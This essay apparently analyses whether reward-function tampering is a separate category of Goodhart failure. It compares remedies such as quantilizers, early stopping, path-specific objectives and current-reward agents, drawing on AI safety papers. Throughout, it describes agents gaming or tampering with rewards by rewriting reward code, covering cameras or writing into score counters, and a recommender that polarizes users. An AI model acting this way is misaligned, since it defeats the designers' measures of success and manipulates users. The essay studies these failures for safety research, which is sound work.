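To make the correction, the agent needs μ, τ and σ. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer’s Curse* (2025) objects that these probability distributions have to come from somewhere. One source is the options themselves. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. This analysis treats the options as members of a common population and estimates the population’s properties. In the example, the spread of the proxy scores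 would reveal the total variance, τ² + σ² = 200, and measuring the same plan several times would reveal σ². But repetition reveals only errors that vary between measurements. If the proxy’s error for a plan is the same every time, the agent can’t detect it without evidence about the goal itself.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests an easier remedy for the disappointment, which is to choose with one proxy and estimate the result with another whose errors are independent. Analysts often omit this step. They fit a model to data, pick the policy that scores highest under the model, and then use the same model to predict how well that policy will do. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner’s Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, warn that such predictions are too optimistic, and use refugee matching as their case study.

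None of these remedies resembles the current-reward design, because regressional Goodhart doesn't require an incentive. The agent selects options whose noise happens to be high, but it doesn't cause the noise and couldn't gain by influencing it.

### Choosing at random among the better options

Extremal Goodhart gets worse as an agent searches harder for a high proxy score, so one remedy is to limit the search. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers for this purpose in 2015. Taylor's abstract, published by MIRI, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

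A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a competent person would take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer of the proxy score.

Restricting the draw to a fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. Let c(a) be the hidden harm of an action, meaning harm that the proxy doesn't count, and let P(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes it. As long as c(a) is never negative,

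Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a).

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the person acted. The bound holds for any kind of harm, so the designer doesn't have to describe it. Taylor also proved that, among agents that satisfy this bound, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy score.

For example, suppose a person would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. For 999 of them, the proxy score is accurate, and the scores are spaced evenly from 0 to 10. The last plan exploits a flaw in the proxy. It scores 100 but does 500 points of hidden harm, so its true value is −400.

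| Agent | Chance of choosing the exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected hidden harm | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% | 100 | 500 | −400 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 10% | 19.0 | 50 | −31.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 1% | 10.4 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Imitator, q = 100% | 0.1% | 5.1 | 0.5 | 4.6 |

The 10% quantilizer does best, but only slightly better than imitation. The 1% quantilizer does far worse than both. The best q depends on how bad the exploit is, which the designer may not know.

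Quantilization limits the loss but doesn't remove the incentive. The exploit still ranks highest, and the 1% quantilizer chooses it 100 times as often as a person would. The lower the designer sets q, the more likely the agent is to choose it. A current-reward agent, by contrast, finds nothing to gain from changing its weights, however thoroughly it searches.

The protection also weakens over a series of choices. If an agent quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 12.5%, it can make a harmful combination up to 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely. If it quantilized the pair as a single decision, the limit would be 8 times.

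The designer needs to know only one thing about the goal, that the base distribution does little hidden harm on average. This is much less than a description of the goal, but this assumption can be false. For instance, people's ordinary actions might have large hidden harms that are offset by equally large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer could multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

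A designer can also let the agent maximize the proxy for a while and then stop it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example in which the true value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y, but the proxy measures only happiness. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The world starts at x = y = 3, with a true value of 6. Maximizing the proxy takes it to x = 4.25 and y = 0, where the true value is only 4.25.

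If the optimizer leaves beauty unchanged for as long as it can, the true value first rises to a total of 6.58, because there are enough spare resources at the start to raise happiness to 3.58. After that, every gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty. An optimizer that stopped at 6.58 would come close to the best possible total of 6.64.

Neth argues that a stopping rule can work even if nobody can measure the true value, provided somebody can tell whether it is going up or down. For the rule to work on an AI system, the system must also let people switch it off. A more ambitious strategy keeps changing the proxy so that it always tracks the features that matter most and least at that moment. Neth objects that this requires measuring how strongly each feature affects the true value, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

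*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall in true reward geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points fill a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which its total reward increases. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction increases both rewards. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which may reduce the true reward.

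Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments. They derived a rule that provably stops training before the fall. To apply it, the designer needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is again partial information about the goal. They also found that the fall was smaller for myopic agents, so shortening an agent's planning horizon can reduce extremal Goodhart without changing the proxy.

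### When the incentive belongs to somebody else

In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent gains by making the proxy misleading. Changing how the first agent evaluates its options doesn't change what the second one wants. Suppose a basketball team picks players by the height they claim, and most players add 10 cm. The team could subtract 10 cm from every claim, but then an honest 200 cm player would count as 190 and lose to a 195 cm player who claims 205, which gives honest players a stronger reason to lie.

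The team could remove the incentive to lie by ignoring claimed heights. In the causal influence diagram for a player, this deletes the arrow from the claim to the team's choice, so lying no longer helps. But the team also loses whatever information the claims contained, whereas a current-reward agent can disregard future changes to its reward function and still use everything it knows about the world. The team could also measure the players itself, but that would improve the proxy rather than change the evaluation.

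*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends keeping the proxy secret so that people can't aim at it, but says this probably wouldn't work against a superintelligent adversary. Its only other suggestion, which it says is not a good plan, is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that adversaries have no room to interfere.

The situation changes if the designer builds the second agent. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the "cobra effect", named after a story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras. A tampering AI agent is in the breeders' position, but its designer decides how it evaluates its options, whereas the authorities couldn't redesign the breeders. The current-reward design requires this control. It would not reduce an outside hacker's incentive to corrupt the same reward function.

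### Tampering as causal Goodhart

Krakovna and Kumar's 2019 mapping challenges the argument in another way, because they class tampering as causal Goodhart, one of the four existing categories. They divide the route from a designer's wishes to an agent's behaviour into stages and assign a kind of failure to the gaps between them. Regressional Goodhart arises between the wishes and the best reward function that the chosen formalism can express, and extremal Goodhart between that function and the one the designer specifies. Tampering arises between the specification and its implementation, for example when a bug lets the agent overwrite its reward.

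They give it the structure U* → U ← W. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, U* is the number of diamonds delivered, U is the reward and W is the pair of weights. W could also be the data from human feedback, the settings of a sensor or the state of an off switch. The agent raises U by changing W, without changing U*. Their examples of graph changes that remove the incentive are training on approval and adding counterfactual variables.

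Manheim and Garrabrant's varieties of causal Goodhart can include both main forms of tampering. Changing the weights resembles metric manipulation, and taping pictures over a camera lens resembles intermediary intervention, in which someone interferes with a link in the chain between the goal and the measure.

On this reading, removing tampering by changing the graph shows that it belongs with the causal failures, where bad behaviour depends on a particular path, but not that it needs its own category. If the reading is right, the same kind of change should also remove bad behaviour that depends on paths unrelated to reward.

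### Cutting paths outside the reward process

The same method works for variables other than the reward mechanism. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the diagrams to find any variable an agent could gain by controlling, and the reward mechanism is only one of its examples. Path-specific objectives turn this analysis into a general design. The designer marks a variable as delicate, and the agent scores each action as if that variable had the value it would have had under some default action.

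Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short way. A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate, the agent scores its plans as if the person were still blocking the short way. Pushing the person and taking the short way then scores 0, so the agent takes the long way.

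The agent still responds to what happens. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way because the path is clear. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting randomly at each step, it sometimes pushed the person by accident, and its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43.

A penalty for pushing would also work in this small example. Path-specific objectives are meant for variables that nobody knows how to assign a value to, such as people's political beliefs. But these objectives require a good model, because experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects more than one step ahead. The designer has to simulate the effects or make further assumptions.

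Pushing the person is a side effect that arises because the reward function omits something the designer cares about. Krakovna and Kumar class such side effects as extremal Goodhart. Pushing isn't reward tampering, because the agent never touches the reward process. The path-specific objective removes the incentive to push without changing the reward function, so the second premise is false as worded.

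The exception is limited, because the design stops an agent only from using the delicate variable as a means. Suppose another route also earned 10 and knocked the person into the river in passing, but the agent would get through just as well if the person stayed put. This route would still score 10 with the person's position held fixed, so the agent would take it.

The method also doesn't help with CoastRunners, where the boat earns reward by hitting the same targets whether it races properly or goes in circles. Marking the targets as delicate would remove the incentive to go in circles, but it would also remove the reward for racing. Cutting a path works only if the unintended way of getting a high score depends on a variable that the intended way doesn't need.

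### Practising basketball to grow taller

Garrabrant's example of causal Goodhart, in which someone practises basketball to grow taller, has the same graph as tampering. Height is the goal U*, skill is the proxy U, and practice is W. Both height and practice increase skill, so the graph is U* → U ← W.

The same kind of change removes the mistake. Suppose a skill test gives half a point for each centimetre of height above 150 and two points for each weekly hour of practice. A person who is 170 cm tall and doesn't practise scores 10. Ten hours of practice a week would raise the score to 30. If the person judges each plan by the score it would bring if practice were held at zero, the practice plan scores 10, the same as doing nothing, so the person no longer has a reason to practise.

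But the person has to know to hold practice fixed, which depends on their goal. If someone else took the same test because they wanted to play well, holding practice fixed would be a mistake. The graph and the proxy are the same for both people, so you have to know their goals to decide which arrow to cut.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* advises checking that a proxy causes the goal before trying to raise the proxy. In this case, that means finding out whether practice makes people taller. To do that, somebody has to measure the height of at least a few people, and so has to know that height is the thing to measure.

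To apply the current-reward design, the designer needs to know which part of the system is the reward function. This is a fact about how the system works, and it doesn't depend on whether the robot's task is to deliver diamonds, play chess or drive to an address. The designer makes one assumption about the goal, that changing the reward function isn't itself part of the task. That is true of almost any task, so the assumption barely narrows down which task the designer has in mind.

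### What each remedy has to know

Mateusz argues in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding how the intervention, the target and the measurement are causally related. Someone who fully understood these relations could work out the best intervention. This describes designers better than tampering agents, since an agent that rewrites its reward function may understand the situation perfectly. But it implies that a designer who knew enough about the goal could avoid any of the four effects. We can therefore compare the remedies by how much of that knowledge they need.

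| Failure | Change in evaluation | What it achieves | What the designer must know about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Shrink scores towards the average | Removes disappointment, and improves the choice if noise is unequal | How closely the proxy tracks the goal for each kind of option |
| Extremal | Quantilize | Limits expected hidden harm | That the base distribution does little hidden harm |
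| Extremal | Stop early | Avoids the later fall in true value | When the true value starts to fall, or how far the proxy may diverge from it |
| Adversarial | Ignore what the adversary controls | Removes the adversary's incentive, but also loses information | Whether the remaining information is still a useful guide |
| Causal, outside the reward process | Hold a variable fixed when scoring plans | Removes the incentive to use that variable as a means | Which variables the agent should not use to raise the proxy |
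| Reward-function tampering | Score futures with the present reward function, ignoring later changes | Removes the incentive if the reward function is private and state-based | That changing the reward function is not part of the task |

The last row differs from the others because the same change works for almost any goal. No such change exists for reward gaming. Suppose two designers use CoastRunners with the same scoring, but one wants the boat to race and the other wants it to hit as many targets as possible. If a new way of evaluating plans uses only the game and its scoring, both boats will behave identically, so at least one designer will get the wrong behaviour. To satisfy both, the method must also use something that differs between their goals.

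The successful remedies for gaming use additional information about the goal. A quantilizer gets it from the base distribution, since people trying to race steer differently from people trying to hit targets. MCVL, which kept an agent away from a faulty bonus in Box Moving, got it from clean seed data. By contrast, the current-reward design would remove both boats' reason to rewrite their scores without either designer having to tell the agent more about the goal.

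The second premise therefore survives in a narrower form. The current-reward design, combined with TI-ignoring planning, removes the incentive for reward-function tampering by changing the evaluation in the same way for every goal, and no such change removes the incentive for the other Goodhart failures. This version doesn't cover input tampering or feedback tampering, because their remedies depend on the goal, as the cure does for the person who wants to be taller. The designer has to know how the goal shows up in the agent's beliefs or in people's behaviour.

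## Whether a removable incentive marks a separate category

The third premise is that if only reward-function tampering has a remedy that works for every goal, then it differs in structure from other failures and is a separate kind.

Failures that need different remedies aren't always different in kind. Two people with the same infection need different drugs if one is allergic to penicillin. In other cases the remedies differ because the illnesses do, as when penicillin can cure a bacterial sore throat but not a viral one. The third premise therefore needs support from an explanation, based on the failures themselves, of why the remedy works on one and not the other.

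### The case for sorting by remedy

Causal influence diagrams provide such an explanation. An agent's actions can affect its reward through the reward function or through the state of the world, and a designer can cut the first path while keeping the second, which is the intended one. In CoastRunners, racing and going in circles affect the reward through the same path, so the designer can't cut one without the other. In regressional Goodhart, no path leads from the agent to the noise, so there is none to cut.

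Categories of this kind are useful because they help engineers predict what an intervention will do. If an agent is rewriting its reward function, an engineer who knows this can change how the agent evaluates possible futures. If the agent is gaming the function, the engineer has to supply better information about the goal.

The category also covers actions that nobody has thought of. Neither decoupled approval nor the current-reward design needs a list of forbidden actions. A more capable agent will find new ways to rewrite its reward function, but they all pass through the same node in the diagram, so cutting the path deals with all of them. This is some evidence that these actions belong in one category.

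Having its own remedy would not be enough to make a failure a separate category. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, sort the sources of misalignment in reinforcement learning and describe ways to remove each type, so every type on their list would qualify. Reward-function tampering stands out because its remedy hardly depends on the goal.

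### Mechanisms and purposes

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about natural kinds, categories supposed to reflect real divisions in the world. On one popular view, a kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps producing them. For example, the symptoms of a disease may occur together because one bacterium causes them all.

Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that human convention unavoidably plays a part in deciding which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Craver therefore doubts that mechanisms can objectively settle scientists' disagreements about which kinds there are.

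Craver's earlier paper, *Dissociable realization and kind splitting* (2004), deals with an inference even closer to the third premise. Neuroscientists commonly assume that if two distinct mechanisms underlie one supposed kind, they must split it. They did this with memory after finding that memory for facts and memory for skills depend on different brain structures. Craver uses this example and another to explore the limits of the inference.

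The same caution applies to Goodhart failures, because how finely to divide them depends on the purpose. A designer choosing how an agent will evaluate its plans should separate reward-function tampering from gaming. A company that wants to know how often its agents falsely appear to succeed may prefer to count rewritten tests and flattery together, because both make the measured result better than the real one. The company doesn't have to use two categories just because the failures differ in causal structure.

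### One pattern behind several remedies

If different remedies mean different categories, tampering itself seems to split into several categories. A current-reward agent can still put pictures over its camera, and a belief-based reward doesn't stop an agent from influencing the people who teach it.

Everitt and colleagues observe that all of their designs except history-based rewards keep a sensitive variable off the path that the agent optimizes. These designs evaluate the future with the current version of the variable, use a latent variable (a hidden quantity that the agent can learn about but can't influence), or do both.

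| Design | What it holds at the current version | What it treats as latent |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward agent | Reward function | – |
| Belief-based reward | Predictive model | – |
| Direct learning | Learning process | Intended reward function |
| Counterfactual reward | Learning process | Reward function the agent would have had under the safe policy |

A design that uses current versions has to deal with time-inconsistency. Latent variables avoid this, but they are harder to specify and take more computation to optimize.

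History-based rewards are an exception because they leave the path in place and withhold the reward from an agent that uses it.

The pattern shows that the remedies are related, but it doesn't fully unite the kinds of tampering. Input tampering fits only in part, because belief-based rewards hold the predictive model fixed but not the camera.

The pattern also extends beyond tampering. Everitt and colleagues expect both approaches to be useful for other problems, and path-specific objectives support this. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and it is vulnerable to deliberate influence. They give several reasons why a reward might be hard to specify. If an agent changes its reward function's code, the new code may no longer penalize the change. Manipulating a market price can be illegal, and ranking a person's political beliefs may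 be unethical.

A single method removes the incentive to influence all three, but only the code is part of a reward process. Sorting by this method, as in the reply, would avoid splitting up reward tampering, but only by making it one case among many in a broader category of delicate things.

### Whether decoupled approval fits

Uesato and colleagues consider their method, decoupled approval, similar to the current-reward design. A current-reward agent can learn a model of the world and of its rewards from past data, then plan entirely inside that model. The actions it tries while planning are simulated, so they can't affect the real reward function. Decoupled approval also separates the action being evaluated from the action that affects the world.

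But decoupled approval uses neither approach in the table. The agent can corrupt its feedback as much as before but gets no credit for doing so. Decoupled approval doesn't hold the feedback device at its current version, since the action taken may corrupt the device before the feedback arrives, and it doesn't replace the device with something outside the agent's influence.

The connection is clearer in a diagram that starts from the query, because the update reinforces the query. If the corruption is the same for every query, the query affects the feedback only through the supervisor's true approval. The action taken also affects the feedback, through the corruption, but the algorithm samples it separately and doesn't reinforce it. Decoupled approval is therefore a third way of keeping a sensitive variable off the optimized path.

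With self-aggrandizing actions, the corruption also depends on the query. This restores a path from the query through the corruption to the feedback, so the guarantee fails. The same diagram therefore explains both why the method works and its main weakness, which a good causal category should do.

### Somebody has to label the reward function

A more basic objection is that nobody can identify an incentive to tamper until someone has labelled part of the world as the reward function, and changing the label can change whether the same behaviour counts as tampering. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each diamond it delivers and −1 for each rock, and stepping on a tile changes the reward for rocks to +1. If the tile is part of the reward function, an agent that steps on it and delivers one diamond and one rock has tampered to get a reward of 2. Now suppose the tile switches on a machine that polishes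 rocks, the numbers are sale prices, and the owner wants as much money as possible. The states, actions and rewards are the same, but the agent is doing what the owner wants.

The label also changes the remedy's effect. If the designer of a current-reward agent wrongly counts the polishing machine as part of the reward function, the agent would score its plans as if the machine were off. It would deliver only the diamond, for a reward of 1, and the owner would lose half the possible income.

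Even if a current-reward agent needs only query access to its reward function, somebody has to decide which program it queries, and that decision amounts to choosing the label. The agent will use the machine if the program takes the machine's state as an input, but not if the program stores the machine's setting as a fixed number.

Having a label for tampering isn't enough to determine whether a particular event was tampering. In REALab, the simulated world where blocks store the feedback, Kumar and colleagues can measure exactly how far the observed feedback differs from the true feedback, but they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions the feedback device needs. An agent may knock a block while exploring at random, or the world may corrupt the feedback unless somebody prevents it. The researchers therefore recommend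 comparing an agent's performance and the amount of corruption with a baseline agent's.

Sorting by incentive partly avoids this difficulty. Suppose a supervisor's camera runs out of power because a robot didn't recharge it. It may be impossible to say whether the robot tampered with the camera or merely neglected it. But one can still ask whether the robot's design lets it gain from a dead camera, and the answer doesn't depend on how one describes the incident.

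The label is still a human choice, much as Craver argues that people have to decide where a mechanism ends. But the choice isn't arbitrary, because engineers usually know which program computes the reward. Once they have marked it in the diagram, whether a given design cuts the path is a matter of fact. The objection shows that tampering is relative to a description of the system, but not that every description is equally good.

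### Input tampering is also gaming

Everitt and colleagues classify input tampering as a kind of gaming. If they are right, some failures are both tampering and gaming, so the two can't be separate categories.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, draw the line elsewhere. They conjecture that wireheading and reward gaming are the only two kinds of misalignment. They list six things that a wireheading agent might corrupt:

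- the reward signal, or the function that produces it;
- an observation, or the function that turns states of the world into observations;
- a belief, or the procedure that updates beliefs.

How an agent's reward is computed determines which of these it has a reason to corrupt. If the reward comes directly from the state of the world, the agent gains nothing from false observations. If the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, the agent might overwrite the memory where it stores them. Majha and colleagues tested four of the six in small gridworlds, with tiles that corrupted the reward signal, the reward function, the observations or the observation function. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tiles.

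Majha and colleagues therefore classify false observations as wireheading, while Everitt and colleagues classify them as a kind of gaming. The two classifications are easier to reconcile if "gaming" describes what is wrong with the reward function and "tampering" describes what the agent did to exploit it. A reward function that counts diamonds in an image is badly specified because it gives reward for pictures of diamonds. An agent that tapes such a picture over the camera lens has both gamed the function and tampered with its input.

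This makes the vocabulary consistent, but it doesn't support the third premise, which requires a difference in remedy. Like the remedies for gaming, the remedy for input tampering depends on the goal, so if remedies define the categories, input tampering belongs with gaming.

### A picture held in front of a camera

Most people would say that a robot tampers if it holds a picture of diamonds in front of the camera that measures its success, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by the relation between the image and the facts that matter for the task, rather than the whole state of the world. As a loose test, they suggest considering how the image would have differed if somebody had changed one of those facts a moment earlier. With the picture in place, removing a real diamond from the goal area would not change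 the image.

Majha and colleagues compare the agent with one that can act only on the outside world, not on its own rewards, observations or beliefs. They count an agent as vulnerable to wireheading if access to these would change its behaviour. But an agent confined to the outside world could still pick up a picture, so on a strict reading doing so isn't wireheading. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide where the state of the world ends and the observation begins. They loosely count whatever directly affects the sensors as observation, which might include the picture.

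The current-reward design leaves the robot with an incentive to hold up the picture, but a belief-based reward removes it if the robot understands that it is looking at a picture. In that sense, classifying this case by whether the incentive can be removed gives the same answer as intuition.

Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering and the removability test classify the robot's behavior differently when the picture is a poster that was already on the wall. The robot can now get the false reward by turning its head, which the designer always meant it to be able to do. By the definition, the robot is gaming its reward function without tampering with the input. But the same remedy works, because a robot rewarded for its beliefs about diamonds gains nothing from the poster either. Many people would see a difference between making a false image and looking at one, and removability doesn't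 reflect it.

### A user persuaded to want easier things

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that recommends 30 political articles to a user, one after another, and gets reward for clicks. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Simulated users who see articles from the opposing side become more attached to their own, which simplifies an effect that researchers have reported on social media.

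A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one, so recommending a right-wing article initially reduced expected clicks by about 0.3. But it also raised the chance of later clicks on left-wing articles, up to a limit of 75%. With a left-wing user, the system, trained with Q-learning, spent most of the first quarter of the sequence identifying the user's side. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, to increase later clicks on left-wing ones. It learned to exploit polarization with all the simulated users except the centrist.

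Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender that changes its user's opinions is engaged in transition tampering, not reward tampering, because the reward function counts clicks correctly throughout and the user's opinions only affect how the world responds to a recommendation. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, treat an assistant that changes its user's preferences as corrupting its feedback, which they compare with the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. The persuasion could be exactly the same in both cases, so the classification depends on whether the modeller counts the user as part of the environment or as the source of feedback.

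It also affects which remedies apply. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that TI-considering, direct-learning and counterfactual agents all need the hidden variable to be uninformative about what happens next, but a user's interests help determine the next click. The TI-ignoring approach transfers more easily. The designer would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original interests, so changing those interests would no longer raise the reward.

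Kasirzadeh and Evans also object that a user who becomes interested in politics without any manipulation would keep getting recommendations based on an outdated model. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that the right causal diagram for such a system depends on how the designers obtained the user model, so even confirming that the path is gone requires examining the training.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that removing the incentive may not give the right result. In their example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Each exposure is worth −100 by Bob's original preferences and +100 by his preferences as a believer. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, exposing him at all three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system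 converts him. If it scores every step by his original preferences, the same plan scores −300, so the system leaves him alone.

That seems to favour scoring by the initial preferences, which is the current-reward idea applied to a person. But if Bob is already a believer when the system starts, the same rule gives constant exposure a score of 300. The system then keeps him a believer, even though he would reject the theories if the exposure stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

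They also point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. If the system encourages Bob to exercise, which he hates at first and later values, many people would want the influence to persist. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the right objective when preferences change, and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

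Here, a designer can remove the incentive to change the user, but changing the user intuitively counts as tampering only in some cases. That depends on whether the influence is legitimate, which the diagram doesn't show.

### A bug that the agent exploits without altering the code

Suppose a reward function reads a coin counter and returns the number of coins. Because of a bug, it returns 1,000 when the counter shows 13. Honest play collects 50 coins, and only the final reward counts. The agent can also write a number directly into the counter, or replace the reward function.

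| What the agent does | Observed reward | Score under the present reward function | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects 50 coins | 50 | 50 | None |
| Stops at 13 coins | 1,000 | 1,000 | Gaming |
| Writes 5,000 into the counter | 5,000 | 5,000 | Input tampering |
| Collects nothing and installs a function that always returns 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | Reward-function tampering |

Stopping at 13 coins exploits a fault in the scoring code without changing the code, so it isn't reward-function tampering. The current-reward design doesn't prevent it, because the present function gives the same 1,000 when the agent queries it about an imagined future. To fix the fault, somebody has to know what the function should have returned. This is gaming by both the definition and the removability criterion.

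Intuition is less clear. Some people would call the trick clever play, and others would call it hacking, since the designer specified the right reward and only the implementation was wrong. Krakovna and Kumar's mapping places tampering in the gap between specification and implementation, which could also suggest classifying the trick as tampering.

The disagreement about the counter is more surprising. The current-reward design removes the incentive to replace the reward function but not the incentive to write 5,000 into memory, even though the two look like the same kind of break-in and the agent might use the same security hole for both. In the Super Mario example, where a bug lets the player run arbitrary code, the design would help if the agent used the bug to rewrite the function that computes its reward, but not if it changed a score that the function reads.

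People tend to distinguish breaking into the machinery from playing within the rules, but the goal-independent remedy applies only to changing the reward function, not to other ways of getting a high score. The third premise can therefore support a separate category for reward-function tampering, but that category leaves out much of what people ordinarily call tampering, including altering the counter and putting a picture in front of the camera.
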